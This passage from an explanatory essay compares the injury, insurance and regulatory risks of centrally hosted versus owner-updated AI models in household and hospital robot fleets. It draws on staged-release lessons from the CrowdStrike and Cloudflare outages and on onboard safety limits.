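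The expected number of injuries is the same on both sides if g is 0.144, or about one fleet-wide event every seven years. Over 50 years, slow delivery of fixes would injure 1,440 people, and the hosted fleet would injure more only if it had more than seven fleet-wide events.

The model leaves out injuries that happen before a fix is ready, because both fleets have them. It also counts a cut finger and a death as one injury each. The assumption that the robots work continuously matters less. If they worked only two hours a day, both averages would fall to a twelfth, and the hosted fleet would still average fewer injuries. However, an attacker could choose to strike at dinner time, when most kitchen robots are busy.

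### Fleet size changes the worst day

Both formulas contain N, so it cancels when we compare them. Slow delivery injures one person a year for every 347 robots, and the central channel injures one for every 2,500, whether the company has a thousand robots or a million. A family choosing a robot could ignore fleet size if it cared only about its own average risk.

The number of people injured in a single event still grows with the size of the fleet. With these values, an event injures 20 people in a fleet of 1,000 robots, 200 in a fleet of 10,000 and 20,000 in a fleet of a million.

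A single flaw can also affect more robots than any one company has in its fleet. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that AI products rely on a small number of model providers, which makes simultaneous losses more likely. If five robot makers rent the same hosted model, a bad version could reach all five fleets. If the fleets are the same size, a maker that looks only at its own customers will count only a fifth of the robots at risk.

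### A vendor-updated fleet gets most of the benefit

With these values, each hour of average delay adds 0.04 injuries a year. If a vendor-updated fleet receives fixes in 24 hours on average, the delay causes 0.96 injuries a year, compared with 28.8 for the owner-updated fleet, so hosting can prevent less than one further injury a year.

The vendor-updated fleet also has a central channel, so it can have fleet-wide events. If events are equally frequent and severe in both fleets, hosting is better by that 0.96. But if hosting causes 0.0048 more events a year, or one more every 208 years, the advantage disappears. No company could measure such a small difference. The difference could also favor either fleet, since hosting removes the robot's signature check but makes a bad release easier to undo.

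An average delay of 24 hours may be optimistic, though. If 3 per cent of the robots never receive a fix, the average over the following year rises to about 286 hours, even if every other robot updates within a day. That delay would lead to 11.4 injuries a year, and hosting would remain safer unless it caused an extra event more often than about once every 17 years. A vendor that wants to match a hosted fleet should therefore focus more on reaching robots that never connect than on shortening a download from a day to an hour.

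### Which inputs decide the result

Compared with the owner-updated fleet, central hosting prevents 7.2 times as many injuries as it adds. Changing any one input by more than a factor of 7.2 can reverse the result.

| Change | Prevented per year | Added per year | Safer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 4 | Hosted |
| Fixes arrive in 4 days on average (L = 96) | 3.84 | 4 | Owner-updated, barely |
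| Flaws are a tenth as dangerous (h = 0.0000001) | 2.88 | 4 | Owner-updated |
| Events happen every 5 years (g = 0.2) | 28.8 | 40 | Owner-updated |
| Events are ten times as dangerous (H = 0.1) | 28.8 | 40 | Owner-updated |
| Events last a day (D = 24) | 28.8 | 48 | Owner-updated |

A company can learn some of these inputs from experience. It can count the flaws it fixes and measure how long robots wait for updates. After enough injuries it can estimate h, though owners may not report minor injuries. It can also partly control p by releasing updates in stages, which can stop a bad version before it reaches most of the fleet.

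The company knows much less about g and H. The injury rate during an event could easily be a hundred times higher if an intruder makes robots swing their arms at people than if a bad update makes them grip glasses too hard. A high H also tends to mean a shorter D, because people switch off an obviously dangerous robot, so a subtle fault can do more harm in total. The fault in the earlier rollback example injured 288 people over 48 hours with an H of only 0.0006.

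A clean record is weak evidence about g. If the true rate were one event every seven years, a fleet would have about an even chance of getting through its first five years without one. Its chance of going 21 years without an event would be about 5 per cent, so it would take a clean record of about that length to make so high a rate implausible. By then the company will have replaced its model and servers many times, and the early years may be poor evidence about the current system.

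Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, offer a way to handle numbers like g. They use "frequency" for what people can measure in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. When data are scarce, they argue, only probability is available. They also recommend adding an "other" category to any list of possible accidents, to cover those nobody has thought of. The robot company would have to give this category a probability too, and the fact that no such accident has happened yet would be one piece of evidence. This is better than leaving it at zero, but it is still a judgement, and a company that wants to host its model has a reason to judge g to be low.

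### Attackers respond to the fleet

A constant g makes some sense for accidents, because engineers don't make mistakes more often when more people could be hurt. It makes less sense for attacks, because attackers choose their targets, and a fleet of a million robots offers them more cameras to watch through, more owners to blackmail and more publicity than a fleet of a thousand.

If attacks become more common as the fleet grows, N no longer cancels. If g is 0.02 for 10,000 robots and rises in proportion to fleet size, hosting stops being safer on average at 72,000 robots, where g reaches 0.144. The real relationship between g and fleet size is unknown. A larger company can also afford better security, which could keep g from rising as fast, or even reduce it.

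Terrorism researchers have argued about the same problem. A common formula calculates risk by multiplying the threat of an attack by the target's vulnerability and by the consequences. Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk the most. According to a summary on SecurityInfoWatch, he recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence accordingly. For a robot company, that would mean asking what an attacker would try after the company had secured its update system, which might be bribing an engineer.

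*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) goes further, arguing that defenders can't produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do, because attackers often know things that defenders don't. An intruder who has already stolen a password knows that an attack is likely this month, while the company may still expect only one every 50 years. The company can still use the break-even figure to ask whether it has good reason to think that successful attacks will be rarer than one every seven years, but it should not present its estimate of 0.02 a year as a measurement.

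### Are 200 injuries at once worse than 200 spread out?

So far the calculation has treated an injury as equally bad whether it happens alone or along with 199 others. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a likely small harm with an unlikely large one. They would rather show the whole range of outcomes than one average. With exactly four flaws a year and independent accidents, slow delivery would usually injure between 18 and 40 people, while the central channel would usually injure nobody and occasionally injure 200.

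The range doesn't determine how much the bad year should count. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two risks with the same average number of deaths. Someone with this preference might reject central hosting even though it prevents more injuries on average.

The best argument for minimising average harm is that a broken wrist is just as bad for the person who has it, however many other people were hurt that day. Refusing to host the model to avoid the 200-injury event would mean accepting about 25 extra injuries a year. These would happen one at a time, in separate kitchens, and would probably never make the national news. Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk* that Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, yet few people would call the 552 deaths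 on its roads in 2010 a catastrophe.

Standard cost-benefit analysis supports this view. It multiplies the expected number of deaths prevented by a fixed value per life, so it places no extra value on preventing deaths that happen together. According to Stefánsson, many people think that rationality requires choosing the option with the best average outcome, at least when the probabilities are known. He notes that people risk their lives for small gains all the time, for example by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

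Most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review also count against catastrophe aversion. In one, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. But these questions are hypothetical, and the answers change with the wording and the subject. One study found strong aversion to catastrophic nuclear accidents, while another found none for road accidents, perhaps because people feel they have more control on the road. People may feel they have little control over a robot that takes its instructions from a distant server, so their attitude to robot accidents may be closer to their attitude to nuclear ones.

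Fairness can also be a reason to accept the risk of one large harm. In a study by Keller and Sarin, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders, either by giving everyone a small dose or by giving half of them a double dose and the rest nothing. The expected number of deaths was ten either way, and sharing the serum made a large death toll slightly more likely, yet all but one person chose to share it. A hosted fleet similarly exposes everyone to the same small chance of harm from a fleet-wide failure, while owner-updated robots concentrate harm on the households that update last, including people who don't know how to update.

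Defenders of giving large disasters extra weight can answer that one large disaster does more damage than separate accidents that kill the same number of people. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors. Losing one would be a tragedy, but losing both would also leave everyone without medical care. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the first danger because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much damage to society as losing 200 people.

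Someone who minimises the average can accept much of this by counting the further damage. If hospitals can't treat everyone after a fleet-wide event, the people who die waiting should be counted in H. The two sides then disagree only about whether simultaneous injuries are worse for any other reason. Sunstein's argument is strong for disasters that could break a society, but 200 injuries spread across a continent would not do that. It is stronger for a fleet of a million robots, or for one that does most of the physical lifting in a single city's hospitals.

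Rheinberger and Treich describe a measure that raises the number of victims in each accident to a power, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, only the average matters, and a higher value gives large accidents extra weight. In the first example, hosting loses its advantage when γ reaches about 1.37, because the 200-injury event then counts as much as 1,440 separate injuries. In a fleet of a million robots, it loses its advantage at a γ of about 1.2. Fleet size therefore matters again as soon as large accidents get any extra weight. The road study put γ at 0.84, which would make the 200-injury event count as only about 86 separate injuries.

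Some European regulators apply a similar idea to industrial accidents by limiting how often an accident may kill at least a given number of people. The limit gets stricter as that number rises. A catastrophe-averse limit requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be more than ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. A regulator that set one for robots would have to justify its choice of γ, since a small change in γ could decide whether central hosting is allowed.

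The stronger reason for caution may be that nobody knows g. Stefánsson discusses a rule for people who can give only a range of probabilities. They judge each option by its average outcome at the worst probability in the range, then choose the best one. Suppose experts agree only that g is between 0.005 and 0.2. The central channel then adds between 1 and 40 injuries a year, and under the cautious rule hosting is worse because 40 is more than 28.8. Stefánsson says the rule is arguably too cautious and mentions a compromise that gives some weight to each end of the range. With equal weights, the figure is 20.5 injuries a year, so hosting is better.

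### When one failure produces every claim

Insurers have a practical reason to care about the worst case, because they must pay all the claims when they arrive. Suppose each injury leads to a $100,000 claim. The delay in the owner-updated fleet costs $2.88 million a year, and the insurer can plan for that because the total changes little from year to year. The central channel costs $400,000 a year on average, but a single event, which could happen in the first year, produces $20 million in claims, or 50 years of premiums if the insurer charges only the average.

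The insurer therefore has to keep $20 million available. If holding that reserve costs 10 per cent a year, the total cost of covering the central channel is $2.4 million, still less than the cost of slow delivery. Above about 12.4 per cent, hosting becomes more expensive to insure than slow delivery, even though it causes fewer injuries. For a fleet of a million robots, the threshold is the same but the reserve is $2 billion.

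Insurers may be unwilling to cover that much. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's AI agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses caused by a failure at an AI provider, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. If many customers depend on the same AI model, its failure can affect all of them at once, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the largest possible loss. The study found no product that publicly offered to cover such losses across many policyholders. It looked at insurers'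 public statements, not signed contracts, and most of the threats it examined concern software, so cover for robot injuries could differ.

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) points out that some digital risks are much more likely than others to cause many losses at once. A fault that appears only when sunlight hits a glass hob at a certain angle would produce scattered claims, even though every robot has it. An insurer could cover that fault in a hosted fleet much as it covers house fires, but refuse to cover a break-in at the host's servers.

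Insurers can also spread their coverage across customers of different hosts. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models ordinary times, when cloud failures affect customers separately, and a crisis, when one provider fails for all its customers. It recommends that insurers balance the number of customers who depend on each provider, much as they avoid covering too many houses on one flood plain. This limits the insurer's losses from a single failure but doesn't protect the people whose robots use the host that fails.

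Their model also suggests that D can be too short. After the cloud service returns, a business may need days to restart its systems and check its data, and it keeps losing money in the meantime. A hospital whose lifting robots had injured patients would probably inspect every robot before using any again, and its staff would have to lift people by hand until then.

If private insurers refuse to cover the largest losses, governments may have to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to back it, according to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The comparison with AI comes from a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes $100 billion in direct losses. The company sells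 AI insurance, so it benefits if businesses take such scenarios seriously. Leung and colleagues consider a government guarantee for AI losses but expect it to come last, if at all, since no disaster has yet forced governments to act. They also warn that it would need deductibles, because a company that doesn't pay for its own disasters has less reason to prevent them.

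## Whether staged releases and onboard backups remove the trade-off

A robot company can do a lot to prevent a fleet-wide disaster without giving up central hosting. People who take this middle position want the company to keep the ability to fix every robot at once but use it only in emergencies. Most new versions would go out as a *staged release*, in which a few robots are updated first and the rest follow only if no problem appears. Each robot would also have some protection of its own against bad commands and server failures.

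| Measure | Faulty release | Attack | Lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Catches common faults early | Little help if the intruder can skip the stages | Helps if a new version causes the outage |
| Automatic rollback | Cuts it short, if the monitoring detects it | Little help if the intruder can switch it off | Helps if a new version causes the outage |
| Approval by two people | Catches careless mistakes | Stops an insider who acts alone | Prevents some mistaken shutdowns |
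| Separate server groups | Helps if they update on different days | Helps if they have different passwords and keys | Keeps the other groups running |
| Retained earlier version | Gives the company something to return to | Helps recovery if the intruder can't alter it | Helps if the new version won't run |
| Onboard fallback and limits | Block the most violent movements | The same, if the host can't change them | Let the robot stop or finish safely |

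Staged release and automatic rollback both run on the company's servers, so an intruder who controls the servers can bypass them. A vendor-updated robot can hold every new file for three days before installing it, but a hosted robot can't delay updates this way because they are installed on the servers.

If the servers reject any change that hasn't been approved by two people, an engineer who wants to sabotage the model needs an accomplice. The rule has to cover written instructions and server settings as well as new models. It does little about a flaw that neither approver can see.

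Separate server groups can fail together if the company makes the same mistake on each, as DJI did with its regional servers. A fault in only one group can also be harder to diagnose.

The company has to keep testing the earlier version with the robots' current hardware and store a copy where an intruder can't reach it. Automatic rollback restores that version as soon as a monitoring program detects trouble, without waiting for an engineer. The program could count dropped objects, emergency stops and unusually hard contacts. But if a new version leaves pans hanging over the edge of the counter, those counts may not change until a pan falls.

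### What a hundred trial robots can detect

If a fault injures somebody an average of h times per robot-hour, the chance of seeing no injuries in T robot-hours is e^(−hT). That chance falls to 5 per cent when hT is about 3, so a company needs about 3/h robot-hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury.

| Injuries per robot-hour (h) | Robot-hours needed | With 100 trial robots | With 1,000 trial robots |
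|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 3.4 years | 125 days |

These times assume that the robots work around the clock. The top row uses the injury rate of the fleet-wide event that injured 200 people in the earlier expected-harm model. If the company had first tried the faulty version on 100 robots for three hours and stopped at the first injury, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of hurting one person instead of 200. Including the 5 per cent chance that the trial misses the fault, the average number of injuries falls from 200 to about 11.

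A trial also delays good versions, so a long one can do more harm than it prevents. In the same model, each hour of delay in delivering fixes adds 0.04 injuries a year. A three-hour trial before every fix therefore adds 0.12 injuries a year, and looking for gross faults is well worth that delay. A six-day trial adds about 5.8, which is more than the four injuries a year that the central channel was causing without a trial.

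Staged releases will miss most rare faults. At the injury rate in the bottom row, even the whole fleet of 10,000 robots would have to run for 12.5 days to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one injury. Such a fault hurts only one person every 100 hours across the fleet, so the company has time to react. A fault is more dangerous if it does nothing until the same trigger reaches every home. For example, a trial in October can't test how robots will behave around Christmas trees.

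The choice of trial robots matters too. If a flaw appears only in kitchens with a certain kind of glass hob, and 1 per cent of kitchens have one, a random group of 100 kitchens has a 37 per cent chance of including none. A trial group of employees' homes could be even worse if few employees live with small children or frail parents.

Companies can shorten a trial by counting near misses as well as injuries. If a fault causes 100 near misses for each injury, a trial with 100 robots would probably show a near miss within 12.5 days, compared with 3.4 years for an injury. But some near misses happen with any version, so engineers have to judge whether the new version causes more.

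Detecting that an update has made a robot model worse is harder than it sounds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives several examples of further training that seemed to do so. Training on the experience of only two robots cut the success rate at unplugging and moving a phone from 60 to 40 per cent. With 120 test runs for each version, a drop that large is easy to detect. The success rate at packing a phone fell from 79 to 71 per cent after training with eight robots, but a difference of that size in 120 runs could be chance. Dangerous behaviour is usually much rarer than failure to pack a phone, so a small increase in it is even harder to detect.

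### CrowdStrike's changes after July 2024

CrowdStrike was already releasing its Falcon program in stages before its failure in July 2024. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new version went first to its own computers and then to early adopters. But the failure came from a file of detection rules, which CrowdStrike released without those stages.

Within three weeks, CrowdStrike had changed how it released rule files. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that the files now pass through a series of "deployment rings", or groups of computers, before full release. The company also added a check on the number of fields, gave customers more control over when rules arrive and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. That September, senior vice president Adam Meyers told Congress that customers could choose to get new rules early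 or later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024).

CrowdStrike later dealt with computers that crashed before they could download a good file. Its *One Year Later* (2025) says that Falcon can now detect when a computer keeps crashing and switch itself into a safe mode. Customers can also set separate schedules for test machines and critical ones, or lock their computers to one version of the rules.

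A hospital might want the same arrangement for hosted robots. The host could try a new model on one robot in an empty training room a week before switching the robots that lift patients to it. The delay would give the hospital some of the protection against bad releases that an owner who updates slowly has, but it would also leave the hospital exposed to old flaws for longer. If every hospital asked to go last, the host would also have no hospital willing to test the new version.

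Most of what is known about these reforms comes from CrowdStrike itself. Analysts quoted by Cybersecurity Dive thought the reforms showed that the company was serious, but one said they would have to be judged by how they worked in practice. The company's wider resilience programme was then still largely conceptual. The rings would very probably have caught the July 2024 file, because it crashed computers as soon as they loaded it. They would be less likely to catch a rule that caused trouble on one computer in a million.

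### When a fix can't wait

Staged release is hardest to justify when the new version closes a security hole that attackers already know about. While the fix is tested on a few robots, the others remain open to attack. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, faced this problem on 5 December 2025.

Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a critical hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. They gradually rolled out a change that let Cloudflare's filter examine up to one megabyte of each web request instead of 128 kilobytes. During the rollout, they also switched off an internal testing tool. That change went to the whole network at once and triggered an outage, according to Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare's own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter of its web traffic* (2025). The outage affected about 28 per cent of the applications behind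 Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange: Fail Small" Resilience Plan* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, an outage of more than two hours had also followed a near-instant global change.

The urgent security fix went out in stages, but the damage came from a side change that didn't, probably because it looked too minor. A robot company could make the same mistake if it released new models in stages but let engineers edit prompts for the whole fleet at once.

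Cloudflare described the speed of its system as a feature, but concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". It decided to release settings in the same controlled way as code, which requires each team to define in advance how it will recognise and respond to a failed release. The company also revised its "break glass" procedures for bypassing normal controls in an emergency. By May 2026 Cloudflare said it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages, though the next one may have a different cause.

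How long to test an urgent fix depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose a successful attack would injure 200 people, and a security fix has a 1 per cent chance of containing a gross fault that would also injure 200. Releasing the fix immediately causes two injuries on average, and a three-hour trial on 100 robots cuts that to about 0.1. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent an hour, the delay adds six injuries from attacks, so the company should skip the trial. If the chance is 0.01 per cent an hour, the delay adds only 0.06, so the trial is worth running. The two choices cause the same number of injuries when the chance is about 0.3 per cent an hour, though no company could estimate it that precisely.

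How quickly a company can safely release a fix also depends on what the fix changes. When DJI tightened the permissions on its servers, it changed who could connect to the robots, not how they moved. The most likely bad result of such a change is that legitimate owners lose the connection. A company whose robots stay safe without the server can therefore release these fixes faster.

### Restrictions that cause accidents

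An operating restriction needs less testing than a new model because engineers can read the rule and think through what it will do, which they can't do with billions of retrained parameters.

But a restriction can also hurt people. If a ban on picking up hot pans reaches a robot that is already carrying one, the robot may put it down on the nearest surface or stand still with it next to a child. A rule against touching hot pans could also stop a robot from moving one off a burning hob. A robot lifting a patient would have to let go to follow a rule that keeps robots a metre away from people. The harmful change in Cloudflare's case was also an instruction to switch something off.

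A company can avoid many of these accidents by applying a restriction only to new tasks. It can also write the likely restrictions in advance and test them on robots in the middle of a task. Even in an emergency, it could try the restriction on 1,000 robots for 18 minutes, which is long enough to catch an obvious fault. Changes to the model itself should get a longer trial, especially if a restriction is already protecting people while the engineers work.

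### Limits on the robot itself

The robot can refuse some commands whatever the host does. Chiam and colleagues expect large robot makers to run the heavy models in data centres, but they still think robots need simple fallbacks for when the network weakens or fails. They list three safeguards: a timer that detects late responses, a regular signal from the server whose absence triggers the fallback, and an age limit on commands. The age limit matters because a movement that was safe two seconds ago may not be safe if somebody has since walked into the room.

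A robot can also limit its own force, speed and reach. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that safety checks such as these limits should be separate from the AI model and impossible to bypass when the robot moves. They say that training a model to be safe improves its usual behaviour, but if the model meets a situation unlike its training, only a mechanism outside the model can stop the resulting movement.

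Their design has two gates. The first checks the robot's plan and can send it back for another attempt, and the second checks each movement just before the motors carry it out. The second gate can prevent a collision, but it can't detect when handing somebody a knife is dangerous. The first gate might, but if it uses a language model, it can misinterpret the scene or be tricked. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) likewise call for layers of safeguards that take account of context, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

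If a central host can change these limits remotely, an intruder in its servers can remove them. Requiring someone to be at the robot to change them prevents this, but then the company can't quickly correct a bad limit, and the robots stay exposed to it for as long as they would to a flaw in an owner-updated model. It makes sense to lock only a few simple limits that should rarely need changing, such as maximum force, and to leave judgements about pans and knives to software that the company can update remotely.

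The limits also have to be hard to change from the rest of the robot. Laflamme warned that an attacker who broke into Unitree's G1 humanoid could turn off its collision detection. A separate safety chip that accepts changes only through a cable would be harder to disable than a program on the robot's main computer.

The fallback can itself be a source of common-cause failure. If it works 999 times in 1,000 and a server failure makes 10,000 robots use it at once, about ten will fail together. The company may also know little about how well the fallback works, because robots seldom need it. It could find out by cutting the connection to a few trial robots, first with dummies in place of people and then during ordinary tasks.

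### Ninety-six robots and one cloud

The 96-robot training run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* may be the largest published test of some of these ideas. The robots, all two-armed AgiBot G2s at one site, packed phones into boxes. A model on cloud servers sent them their movements through a dedicated 30-gigabit link, so this was a hosted fleet. Staff monitored the robots' safety, reset the tasks and recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

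An incident occurred every 22 minutes on average. The study traced 19 of the 30 incidents to a computing or network fault, nine to a hardware fault such as a bad joint or battery, and two to a robot that wasn't ready. The incidents affected 22 of the robots. The longest hardware fault lasted 72 minutes.

Most of these faults did not spread beyond the robot where they started. The control system restarted that robot's program and left the others alone. Across 14 of the fault events, the fleet typically completed 99 per cent as many attempts in the ten minutes after the fault as in the ten minutes before, and 88 per cent in the worst case. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have completed only 74 per cent as many attempts if every fault had forced a ten-minute restart of the whole system.

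The system also guarded against outdated commands. When a robot's program crashed, the server might still be working out a movement for the scene as it was before the crash. Each command therefore identified the program instance that had requested it, and the restarted program rejected any command meant for the previous instance. Without this check, the robot could have moved according to a scene that no longer existed, without producing an error message.

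Some faults did spread. One computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes of each other, and they did not return before the run ended. This is a small example of the risk of sharing hardware, since a hosted fleet might have thousands of robots.

The trial is good evidence that a cloud-controlled fleet can keep working when individual robots fail, but it doesn't show what happens when the cloud fails. The researchers' model of how recovery depends on fleet size leaves out shared failures of the servers or the link. If the link had failed, all 96 robots would have stopped receiving commands at once. The low losses also come from a single day of about seven working hours, and the researchers did not test how well the robots would resist an attacker.

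### What the law requires of updates

Three sets of rules deal with updates, and each covers different machines. None requires a staged release.

| Rules | Robots covered | Main duties on updates | Start date in the adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Road vehicles, including robotaxis, where countries apply it | A certified system for managing updates, protection against false ones, and a return to the old version or a safe state if one fails | July 2024 for all new vehicles in the EU |
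| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most robots that connect to a network, but not cars or medical devices | Free security updates without delay, installed automatically by default where that suits the product | 11 December 2027, but 11 September 2026 for reporting duties |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Factory robots and other machinery, but not cars or most household appliances | Protection of safety software from corruption, and a record of changes to it | 20 January 2027 |

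At the end of 2026, few of these duties applied to robots other than vehicles. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a security flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give them more detail within 72. This duty applies to robots already on sale, but the Act doesn't yet require the maker to deliver a fix. The Act is also limited to security, so it would cover strangers looking through a vacuum's camera but not a robot that leaves pans on the edge of the counter because its model judges distance badly.

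The UN regulation doesn't govern Waymo's American cars, because the United States doesn't apply it. In the EU, a robot that lifts patients may count as a medical device, in which case separate rules would apply instead of the Cyber Resilience Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses the conflict between speed and caution. It requires manufacturers to keep security fixes separate from new functions where that is technically feasible. A company can then release the fix quickly and test the new function for longer. Owners must also be able to postpone automatic security updates, but they cannot postpone changes a host makes on its own server.

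The Machinery Directive, which applies until the new regulation replaces it, requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically if it loses the signal. The new regulation instead requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation. This is a better rule for a robot holding a patient, since stopping may be dangerous.

Whether a change to a hosted model counts as an update depends on which rules apply. The UN regulation defines a software update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version, including changes to its settings. A company that changes a model on its own server sends no package to the vehicle, so the definition probably doesn't cover the change.

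The Cyber Resilience Act covers more, because it treats some remote computing as part of the product. Remote computing counts if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions and the robot's maker either designed the software or was responsible for its design. A robot company's own hosted model would normally qualify, so the company would have to fix security holes in the model as well as in the robot. A rented general-purpose planner that someone else designed may not qualify.

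The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely. A maker could argue that this duty doesn't cover a hosted model, because the model isn't installed on the robot. But the regulation also covers "substantial modifications" by digital means, which are changes that the manufacturer did not plan for and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new safety assessment. A host could probably avoid those duties for routine new versions if the robot's manufacturer had planned for such updates in its original risk assessment.
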